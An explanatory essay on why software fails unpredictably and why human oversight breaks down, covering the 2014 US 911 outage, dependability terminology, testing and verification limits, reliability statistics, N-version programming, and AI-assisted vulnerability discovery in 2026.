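# Why software fails unpredictably and why human oversight of it breaks down

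## What counts as a failure of a human-machine system?

A human-machine system is the people, software, equipment and organisation that together carry out a task. Examples include an airliner with its crew and autopilot, a hospital ward where doctors use a program to spot patients at risk of sepsis, and the network of switches, databases and dispatchers behind an emergency telephone number. Software does much of the work in these systems, and usually somebody watches it or stands ready to take over. Since about 1980, engineers have been refining a vocabulary for the ways these systems fail. Legal scholars have taken a fresh interest in the subject now that software runs cars, drones and medical devices, where a mistake can injure someone.

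Whether a human-machine system has failed is not always obvious. A program may follow its instructions exactly while people go without the service they need, and a component may stop working without anyone outside the system noticing.

### Fault, error and failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from dependability engineering, the study of when a computer system can justifiably be trusted to do its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers to its users stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's condition, such as its stored values, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

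Suppose a hospital program that calculates doses from body weight contains a fault, a wrong conversion from pounds to kilograms. As long as the staff enter every weight in kilograms, the fault has no effect, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant. When a nurse enters a weight in pounds, the fault becomes active and produces an error, a wrong dose in the computer's memory. The nurse may correct the entry before the program uses the figure, but if the program prints the wrong dose, it has failed.

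Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the same event can be a failure at one level and a harmless disturbance at the next. When a hospital's software produces a wrong figure, the hospital has not yet failed if a pharmacist reads the figure and rejects it. Any claim of failure therefore has to specify which system failed. A human-machine system includes the pharmacist, whose vigilance helps keep the service correct.

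Avižienis and colleagues argue that a service can comply with its specification, the engineers' description of what the system should do, and still be incorrect because it is unacceptable to its users. They count this as a failure and place the fault in the specification. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from the damage, and may disagree about whether it was one.

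Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics who has studied software safety for decades, says the serious problems with software "have to do with requirements, not coding errors" (quoted in Somers, 2017, *The Coming Software Apocalypse*). Requirements are the rules about what a program should do and when, such as how far a car should open its throttle and under what conditions. Somers adds that software does exactly what its makers told it to do, and fails because they told it to do the wrong thing. A rivet, by contrast, can be the right one for the job and still crack. Traditional reliability engineering developed around parts like that, so engineers build an aircraft engine to withstand 40,000 take-offs and landings and then fit two of them. Neither durability nor a spare helps much against an instruction that was wrong from the start, since every copy of the program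 contains it.

This goes a little too far as a general rule. Programmers also make slips, where the code departs from what they meant, and Avižienis and colleagues list such mistakes alongside bad decisions as sources of faults. But a computer executes a slip just as it executes any other code, so whether the program followed its instructions does not settle whether the system failed.

### The emergency-call outage of April 2014

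In April 2014, people in seven US states lost the ability to reach 911, the national emergency number, for up to six hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, investigated. Its report, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), traces the events in enough detail to distinguish the fault, the failure and the part people played.

The company Intrado ran a centre in Englewood, Colorado, that routed 911 calls to the right local call centres. Many of those call centres still used an older type of telephone line. For each call to one of them, a software module at Englewood reserved a line, logged the reservation and gave the record a number. Intrado had set a maximum for these numbers when it designed the module. At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April, the count reached that maximum and the module stopped reserving lines. Incoming calls timed out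 waiting for a reservation, and more than 6,600 never reached a call centre. The affected areas held over 11 million people, including everyone in Washington State. Nobody appears to have died.

The fault here was a limit on the module's counter, with no provision for what to do when the counter reached it. The fault lay dormant while calls went through normally. The error occurred when the counter reached its limit and the module could no longer create new records. Two failures followed. The module stopped supplying lines, so the emergency service it was part of stopped connecting callers.

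The FCC calls the cause a "software coding error", but that label looks wrong under Leveson's distinction. By the FCC's own account, the program stopped at the limit its designers had set. They apparently chose that limit without asking what would happen to callers once the system reached it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise deliberate choices as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably, and this choice seems to be an example.

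Intrado also had a second routing centre, in Miami, which could have taken over the traffic at once. The automatic switch did not happen because the monitoring software had classed the problem as "low level", so it was left to the staff to respond. Alarms began to reach them an hour after the counter stopped, and eventually there were several thousand. (Somers writes that the programmers had created no alarms for the problem, but the FCC's more exact account shows that there were alarms.) All the alarms were rated minor, a default setting that Intrado's system administrator had accepted. According to Washington State's 911 office, the monitoring system also bundled them into a summary, and nothing in them indicated that emergency calls were failing.

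CenturyLink, the telephone company that held Washington's 911 contract and used Intrado as its subcontractor, says it alerted Intrado at 12:58 a.m. Intrado's staff did not grasp the extent of the problem until around 2:00. A separate 911 outage happened to be under way in Oregon, and for several hours technicians at both companies believed the two had a common cause. King County's 911 office later complained that Intrado had needed to call engineers in from home. At about 6:00 a.m. the staff identified the problem and switched the traffic to Miami by hand, which restored service almost immediately.

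People contributed to the outage mostly by prolonging it. No technician triggered the fault, and moving the traffic was quick once somebody decided to do it. Nearly all of the six hours went on finding out what was wrong. Blaming the night shift alone would be unfair, because the administrator who accepted the default rating and the designers who tied the automatic switch to that rating had influenced what the night shift could see.

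TCS, a contractor that handled emergency routing for Comcast's internet telephone customers, did better with different information. Its system compared the number of calls going out with the number of location look-ups coming back, because a call centre normally makes one look-up for each call it receives. On the morning of 10 April far too few look-ups came back, which set off an alarm, and the two companies rerouted Comcast's calls. In northern California, the FCC found that no affected call centre had noticed the outage. It is hard for a dispatcher to distinguish an overnight outage from a quiet shift, because few calls arrive in either case. Officials there first heard of the outage from FCC investigators.

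Avižienis and colleagues use the term "unsignaled failure" for a loss of service that comes with no warning to the user. Intrado's repairs went some way towards preventing another. The company raised the counter's limit and began checking the count every week, which deals with this particular fault. It also raised the limit in Miami, so the backup had contained the same fault but had not reached its limit. More usefully, Intrado added an alarm that responds to a drop in the share of calls completed in a fifteen-minute period, whatever the cause. Unlike the old alarms, which monitored parts of the system, this one measures whether callers are getting through, which is what defines a failure.

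### In, on and off the loop

Writers on automation classify people by their position relative to a "loop", the process that leads to a decision. In common usage, a person *in* the loop takes part in the decision, while a person *on* the loop oversees a process that runs by itself. People are *off* the loop when nobody does either, as when an employer's program reads job applications and rejects candidates without anyone reviewing the results.

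*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses only two categories, and defines a human in the loop as a person who takes part in one specific decision that an algorithm also helps to make. Examples include a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic program, a pilot who shares the flying with an autopilot, and a commander who rejects a target that an algorithm recommended. The definition also covers anyone who can step in to change or approve an individual decision, so it includes most of the people whom others would describe as on the loop. Many of these people are overseers, whose job is to notice and correct the machine's mistakes.

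The definition covers only people involved in a particular decision, leaving out those who designed the program, selected its data or decided to buy it. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge this limit and even call the definition misleading, because people shape every automated system at some point. They adopt it because lawmakers tend to think this way. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A lift without an operator has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

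In another respect the definition is very broad, because it does not require the person to be useful. Other scholars, including Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, count only people with some meaningful influence on the outcome, and Crootof and Kaminski had each used a similar condition in earlier work. The three authors deliberately drop that condition because they are studying the law as it stands. They find that it regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do what the law expects of them. A definition limited to effective people would exclude these cases, and would make it nearly true by definition that a human in the loop helps.

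Intrado's technicians show why the broad version is useful. Software routed the calls, and the technicians supervised it and could move the traffic elsewhere. Most writers would place them on the loop, but for the decision to switch to Miami, they were also in the loop by Crootof and colleagues' definition. They did not make that switch for about five hours after the first alarm. Intrado was nonetheless relying on them as the safeguard, and anyone who had asked beforehand whether a human could intervene would have been told, correctly, that one could.

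### Two claims to test

Two claims about such systems have become influential in law, and both need checking against the engineering evidence. The first is that software will eventually fail, however careful its makers are. The main proponent discussed here is Bryan H. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder with a computer science degree, best known for his work on software liability, or who pays when a program does harm. In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi (2019) argues that crashes of code are "statistically inevitable" because software is too complex for anyone to guarantee that it won't crash.

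The second claim is that the person meant to catch the failure often cannot. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in the loop often lack the training, information or time to do their part. They say policymakers wrongly assume that joining a person to a machine yields the strengths of both and no new errors, which they call the MABA-MABA trap.

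The claims are related because, if nobody can rule out failures in the software, more of the burden falls on whoever is supposed to catch them. Kaminski reviewed Choi's article warmly in October 2019 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, more than three years before *Humans in the Loop* appeared.

The 2014 outage is consistent with both claims but is weak evidence for either. The FCC concluded that it "could have been prevented", which is surely right, since a higher limit on the counter in Colorado would have been enough. This is compatible with Choi's claim that nobody can find and remove every fault beforehand, because any given fault may look easy to avoid once it has caused a failure. But Choi's claim is about software in general, and one outage cannot prove it.

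The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Intrado's staff missed the failure for hours, but people also ended it. Dispatchers elsewhere gave out ordinary telephone numbers through social media and highway signs, and one county in North Carolina passed its calls to a backup centre and lost none. The version of the claim left to test is therefore "often cannot", since this case already disproves "never can".

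## Why can software not be made free of faults?

In *Software as a Profession*, Choi (2020) argues that nobody can find every fault beforehand because software is so complex. Choi gives a theory of why programs are this complex, then turns to military and aviation software, where developers had the most money and the strongest reasons to get things right.

### Brooks on complexity

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, distinguished two sources of difficulty in software in his 1987 essay "No Silver Bullet". Accidental complexity is the needless difficulty that clumsy designs and poor tools create. Essential complexity comes from the task itself, meaning the data, the procedures and the ways they depend on one another. A payroll program has to handle every tax rule and every kind of leave, however good the programming language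 is.

This division limits what better tools can achieve. If accidental complexity accounts for half of the work, removing all of it only doubles a programmer's output. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental complexity makes up at least nine-tenths of the work, and Brooks did not believe it did.

Brooks also argued that so much essential complexity remains because software has few repeated parts. A car contains hundreds of identical bolts and an office block has dozens of similar floors, so an engineer who understands one understands the rest. A programmer who needs the same operation twice writes it once, as a subroutine, and calls it from both places. Making a program larger therefore mostly means adding *different* parts, and each new part can affect the others. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of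 parts, and it soon exceeds what one person can keep in mind. Choi describes this growth as exponential, which is true only if one counts groups of every size (a hundred parts form 2^100 of those).

### Twenty-five if-then statements

Choi illustrates the problem with an example from Thomas McCabe, who published a measure of program complexity in 1976. An if-then statement makes the computer do something only if a condition is true, so there are two paths through it. Two statements in a row give four paths, three give eight, and twenty-five give 2^25, or about 33.5 million.

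A computer that ran 1,000 tests a second would test 33.5 million paths in a little over nine hours. A program with sixty if-then statements is still small, but it has 2^60 paths, and the same computer would need about 36.5 million years to test them all.

McCabe's measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts only independent paths, a basic set from which one can construct the others, though Choi's use of this example could easily suggest that it counts them all. For the 25 statements, the measure is 26. A tester can exercise every statement both ways in 26 runs, first with every condition false and then with one condition true at a time. These runs would miss a fault that appears only when the third and seventeenth conditions are both true, but another 300 runs would cover every such pair. The 33.5 million figure therefore exaggerates the work needed to catch simple interactions. It is a fairer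 guide to faults that need many conditions at once, since there are over five million ways to choose twelve conditions out of 25.

Even running every path would not be enough, because the same path can behave differently with different numbers. A program that only adds two 32-bit numbers has a single path but 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 million years to try at a thousand per second. Exhaustive testing would have to cover every machine state, meaning every complete combination of stored values and settings that the program can be in.

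Bridges also face more possible loads than anyone could test. But Choi quotes the software engineer Shari Pfleeger, who points out that if a bridge holds up under 500 kilograms and under 50,000, engineers can assume that it will hold up under anything in between. They can't assume this of software, because changing a single digit can send a program down a different path. This seems a better argument than the path count. Large numbers of untested cases matter because engineers can infer so little about them from the tested ones.

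An untested path may work correctly, so none of this proves that any particular program contains a fault. Choi's argument that crashes are inevitable because nobody can test everything also needs the premise that people who write large programs make mistakes and overlook some of them. Experience strongly supports that premise, but it depends on how people work and could stop being true if their methods changed.

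### What the military and aviation standards show

In 1985 the US military issued DOD-STD-2167, a standard for contractors who wrote software for critical missions. It required them to document that they had followed the "waterfall" method, in which engineers settle all the requirements first, then design, build and test the product. The method works well for much conventional engineering, but for software it brought long delays, high costs and abandoned projects. Contractors could not foresee everything a program would need to do, and a requirement they missed at the start was unlikely to turn up in testing, because the tests only checked the program against the written requirements.

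In 1987, a Defense Department task force blamed the specify-then-build approach and recommended early prototypes and gradual development. The military eventually gave up the standard. Choi says this history confirms Brooks's theory in practice, but the confirmation is not fully independent because Brooks chaired the task force.

Aviation loosened its rules too. DO-178, published in 1982 by the industry body RTCA, sorted aircraft software into three levels and required the strict waterfall method only for the most critical. The 1992 revision, DO-178B, increased the levels to five and allowed repeated cycles of design and revision at all of them. Choi calls the result a "veneer" of safety because the standard does not specify how much planning each cycle needs. On this view, aviation's good record owes more to skilled pilots, or to developers who are more careful than the rules require. Choi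 had gone further in *Crashworthy Code*, arguing that a company could spend any amount on quality and "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled" (quoted in Jotwell).

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby (2011), a computer scientist who worked on the verification of aircraft systems, takes a more favourable view of the same standard. He points out that DO-178B gives developers flexibility in their methods but requires extensive evidence. It sets 66 objectives for software at the top level, where failure could be catastrophic, and 28 for software at the fourth level. At the top level, for example, developers must derive tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code's branches, which also exposes code that no requirement calls for. When Rushby wrote, investigators had attributed no crash in passenger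 service to a software error. He concludes that the standard seems to work, though nobody knows exactly how well or why.

Rushby also offers a way to estimate how much quality the process buys. Call software "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure if it is imperfect)

Certifiers assume the worst about the second term and set it to 1, so the failure rate depends only on the first, the chance of imperfection. If the absence of crashes meant a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour, the standard would have to keep the chance of imperfection about that low. Rushby doubts that the failure rate is so low, because several serious incidents suggest it is nearer one in ten million per hour, or worse. Aircraft makers also test complete systems heavily, which might hold the second term below one in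 a thousand. That would leave a chance of imperfection of roughly one in ten thousand. Rushby admits to simplifying this rough calculation, but it makes sense of the idea that more effort raises the chance of perfect software without ever guaranteeing it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed them into dives. Choi argues that the crashes showed how brittle the safety record was. Boeing had let the software depend on a single sensor and, late in the design, had given it more control over the flight path without full recertification. These were bad decisions about what the program should do, and DO-178B mainly checks that the code matches such decisions. Rushby had already found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors.

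The looser standards therefore don't show that money can't buy quality. Aviation spent heavily and seems to have got code that does what its designers asked for, but it was much less successful at making sure they had asked for the right thing. The waterfall method failed the military for a similar reason.

Choi's argument about measurement is stronger. A bridge builder can calculate the load a design will bear, but the main international standard for software quality lists characteristics, such as reliability and efficiency, that conflict with each other and that assessors interpret differently. A buyer who pays for better software has no agreed way to check how much better it is. *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards* (Choi, 2022) adds that gathering more experts in a central agency is unlikely to change this.

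### Proof without listing the paths

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, without checking each path through the program separately. For example, a program might adjust a drug dose in sixty steps, each an if-then statement that may raise or lower the dose, but never to more than 50 milligrams. The dose starts below 50. If it is at most 50 before a step, it is at most 50 afterwards, because the step either leaves it unchanged or sets it to no more than 50. The final dose therefore cannot exceed 50 on any path. The proof needs two cases for each step, 120 in all, and covers all 2^60 paths, about a billion billion.

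Choi's argument from the number of paths is therefore about testing, and does not rule out programs that provably meet their specifications, some of which engineers have built. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, match a formal specification of what the code should do. The proof took about twenty person-years, and a program called a proof checker verified every step.

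The seL4 proof originally held only if the hardware worked, some 600 lines of low-level code were right, and the compiler correctly translated the source code into machine instructions. But when researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers on random programs in 2011, every one produced wrong results. Even CompCert, whose central translation steps had been proved correct, had errors in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed them, about six years of computing time spent on testing turned up no more wrong translations, a far better result than for any other compiler in the study.

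Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar pattern in 2017. They examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 faults, all in the surrounding code, the specifications and the verification tools rather than in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The faults usually occurred where the developers had made a false assumption.

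The drug-dose proof also depends on assumptions about people. It still holds if 50 milligrams is a lethal dose for a child, or if the nurse types the patient's weight in pounds. Rushby separates correctness, which is relative to the written requirements, from perfection, which is relative to what the requirements should have been. A proof can establish correctness but not perfection, because what the requirements should have been is not written down anywhere.

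AI models are now making proofs much easier to produce. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported in September 2025 that ordinary commercial models could write programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, Dafny, and 27% in another, Lean. Models have improved a great deal since. The checker accepts only valid steps, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Who wrote the specification does matter, because a model that writes its own could prove something true but useless, such as that the dose program always produces a number.

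If proofs become easy to produce, the hard part will be deciding what to prove. Rushby observed in 2011 that as systems become more complex, their requirements come to resemble software, with huge numbers of cases to consider. Verification does not remove Brooks's essential complexity, much of which ends up in the specification, where a person still has to notice that a case is missing.

### Old faults that AI models found in 2026

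In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program's source code and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report.

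One fault remained in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers on the internet number the bytes they send so the receiver can report which have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in those reports. OpenBSD never checked that the start of a reported range was plausible, but this was normally harmless. A second flaw could crash the machine if a single report made OpenBSD both delete the only gap in the list and add a new one. Such a report looked impossible, because its range would have to start both below the gap and above everything received so far.

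But the byte numbers wrap round to zero when they get too large, like a car's odometer, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them works only for numbers fairly close together. The missing check let an attacker pick a starting number about two billion away, which made both comparisons true. The crash needed both flaws, which is the kind of interaction Brooks had in mind. A reviewer who looked at either flaw alone had little reason to worry.

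FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, contained another fault for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 of them, so that one slice had the same number as the marker. The program would then write data in the wrong place and crash. MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* reports that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Those runs never reached the machine state in which the line failed, much as Intrado's module had routed calls for years before its counter reached the limit.

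These discoveries support Choi, because people had checked OpenBSD and FFmpeg about as thoroughly as any software. They also suggest that some old faults survived because searching for them was expensive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The method is biased, though, towards faults in how programs use memory. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these partly because an existing tool can automatically confirm that they are real. No similar tool can confirm that a requirement is wrong. A program that accepts pounds where it should have kilograms doesn't crash, so this kind of search could easily miss the error.

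### From finding to fixing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone may use or inspect open-source software, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the company had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

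Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic explained that maintainers were overloaded and that most were still within the customary 90 days for preparing a fix. The second reason was fair in May but less convincing by November, when the security company VulnCheck compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted only 15 new fixes since September.

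VulnCheck's comparison makes the situation look worse than it was. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that no outside expert had reviewed most of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities, so a fairer figure for the share fixed is about 4%. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher count, 629 confirmed fixes, or about one in eight. The lower figure may well be an undercount, since maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it. On either count, most of the disclosed vulnerabilities remained unfixed.

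Checking a vulnerability report often takes longer than writing the fix. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this work at curl, a data-transfer program that Daniel Stenberg maintains and that has billions of installations. Early AI reports were often made up and referred to functions that didn't exist. By October 2026 most were technically sound but still rarely included a fix. Maintainers needed hours or days to decide whether each one described a real vulnerability, and the better reports took longer. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, although a rejected report may still describe an ordinary fault.

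Someone has to do this sorting, but it doesn't have to be the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Organisations that search their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public ledger leaves out faults that partner companies fix quietly in their own products. Finding faults faster has therefore led to faster repairs where the finder has the staff and authority to make them, but in volunteer projects it has mostly lengthened the queue of faults waiting to be fixed.

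The search for vulnerabilities has expanded quickly. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports about 100,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counts about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. These figures count discoveries, so they can rise even if software has not become worse.

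A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses projects whose developers had fixed a fault in the latest working copy of the code but not in the released versions. Meanwhile, the public fix may help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools, can turn the clues in a fix into working attacks. Anthropic has responded by cutting the time maintainers have before it publishes the details, from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

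Hurrying repairs is also risky, because a repair is new code and can contain new faults. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly release in July. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, suggest that hurried repairs contributed to a run of outages at large organisations in November. This is plausible for some of the outages but unproven for the group as a whole. FFmpeg is a clearer example of how changes can do harm. The fault in how it handled the number 65,535 dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

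## Why can nobody predict when software will fail, or how?

Software failures are hard to predict when they come from faults that nobody has found. Once someone has found a fault, the failure it will cause can be easy to predict. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that runs out just after 3:14 a.m. UTC on 19 January 2038. Any not repaired by then will get the date wrong. Intrado's engineers could also have estimated when their counter would reach its limit, if anyone had thought to look.

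It is fairly safe to predict that those faults will cause some failure. It is much harder to predict how often failures will happen or what form they will take, and these two predictions are hard for different reasons.

It may seem odd to talk about chance here, because a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that the uncertainty comes from outside the program. Nobody knows when a user or a sensor will next supply an input that triggers the fault. If each input has the same small chance p of doing so, then over n inputs:

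P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure and the software receives one input a second, the chance of at least one failure is less than half a percent in an hour but more than 92% in a month.

If p is zero, the program never fails, and this may well be true of some programs. It is much less likely to be true of every program in a large collection. If a hospital runs 100 programs and each independently has a 90% chance of containing no faults, the chance that all 100 are faultless is about one in 38,000. Choi's claim that crashes are "statistically inevitable" is therefore safe for software in general, partly because it doesn't specify when a crash will happen, which program will crash or what damage will result.

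### How long a test would have to run

For the flight-control software of an airliner, the usual requirement is no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight. The obvious way to check is to run the software for a long time and see whether it fails. Suppose failures arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Then:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

A tester who sees no failures wants to conclude that the true rate is below λ. The danger is that software with a rate of λ has passed by luck, which happens with probability e^(−λt). To claim confidence C, the tester has to keep that probability down to 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

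t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 99% confidence that software fails on average no more than once in a given interval, a tester has to run it without a failure for about 4.6 times that interval, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free test with one copy | With 1,000 copies at once |
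|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. Their model assumes a constant failure rate, and a rate that changed over time would require even more testing.

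They also consider ways to shorten the test. Running more copies at once reduces the time proportionally, but the systems they had in mind were so expensive that a developer could rarely afford to test more than ten. Running faster than real time helps if the system normally spends most of its time waiting. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could complete the necessary tests in 16 days. Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, so it has no waiting time to remove.

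Computing has become far cheaper since then, which weakens this part of the argument. A company that ran a million simulated copies at once could complete 4.6 billion hours in about six months, if it could automatically tell right answers from wrong ones. It would then have to show that the simulation was realistic enough. If the simulation omitted a situation that arises once in 100 million hours and always makes the software fail, the software could pass the test with a real failure rate at least ten times the permitted one.

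Every reliability estimate based on testing assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood points out that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that engineers have no good method for carrying it over to another. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked well through years of Ariane 4 flights. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, so one value became too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after lift-off.

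### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Developers can also try to extrapolate from how quickly a program has improved as they removed faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an airliner after developers had removed 23 faults. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years, on average, to find it.

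E. N. Adams published data in 1984 that help explain why progress slows down so much. Adams used problem reports for nine IBM software products to estimate how long one copy of a program would run, on average, before each fault caused a failure. Littlewood reproduces the results. In every product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. The most troublesome faults would each cause one about every 19 months, but they made up roughly 1% of the total or less.

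Adams's figures imply that, in the first of the nine products, the 0.7% of faults that show up most often would cause over 40% of the failures, while the third that show up least often would cause less than 1%. The frequent faults tend to turn up first, so early debugging brings large gains. Later faults are harder to find, and removing one makes less difference. Littlewood gives the example of a military-style command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

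A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one computer will appear about twice a year among 10,000 customers. If the product contains hundreds of such faults, the manufacturer can expect regular failures but can't predict which customer will have the next one or which fault will cause it.

### What testing can establish

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli's. They argued that software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. One way to get this result is to assume that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). To be 99% sure that the software will survive the next 1,000 hours, a tester would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure.

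The assumption matters a great deal, because someone with good reason to expect a very low failure rate could be much more confident after the same test. That reason has to come from outside the test, usually from experts' judgement of the design and of how carefully the developers worked. Littlewood notes that such judgements have a mixed record. Engineers' confidence in recent airliners turned out to be justified, but equally competent engineers were wrong about Ariane 5.

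Testing can support more modest claims. Software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Testers measure how likely such a system is to fail when called upon, so they count demands instead of hours. By the same formula, about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The station's original requirement was one in 10,000. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough.

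Even these claims apply only to the version tested. Repairs can introduce new faults, so Littlewood says the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and restart the count from zero.

All these limits concern what engineers can show before they put a system into service. The software may be much better than anyone can show. Butler and Finelli predicted that without major changes in method, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". The airlines' record up to 2011, as Rushby described it, did not support this prediction.

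### Do separately written versions fail together?

Ariane 5 carried a second guidance unit in case the first one broke down. Both units ran the same software, and the second failed in the same way a fraction of a second before the first.

N-version programming is an attempt to get round this. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting mechanism chooses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, even though nobody had tested any version for a failure rate below one in a million runs. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%.

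John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the mid-1980s and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an older program that had already undergone several million tests.

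Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so that would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student did this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at one end, but these students remembered only one of the two cases. All the shared failures that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so the mistakes did not come from one teacher's bad advice.

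Versions can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult and each version has a 10% chance of failing on them, but no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that we would expect if their failures were independent.

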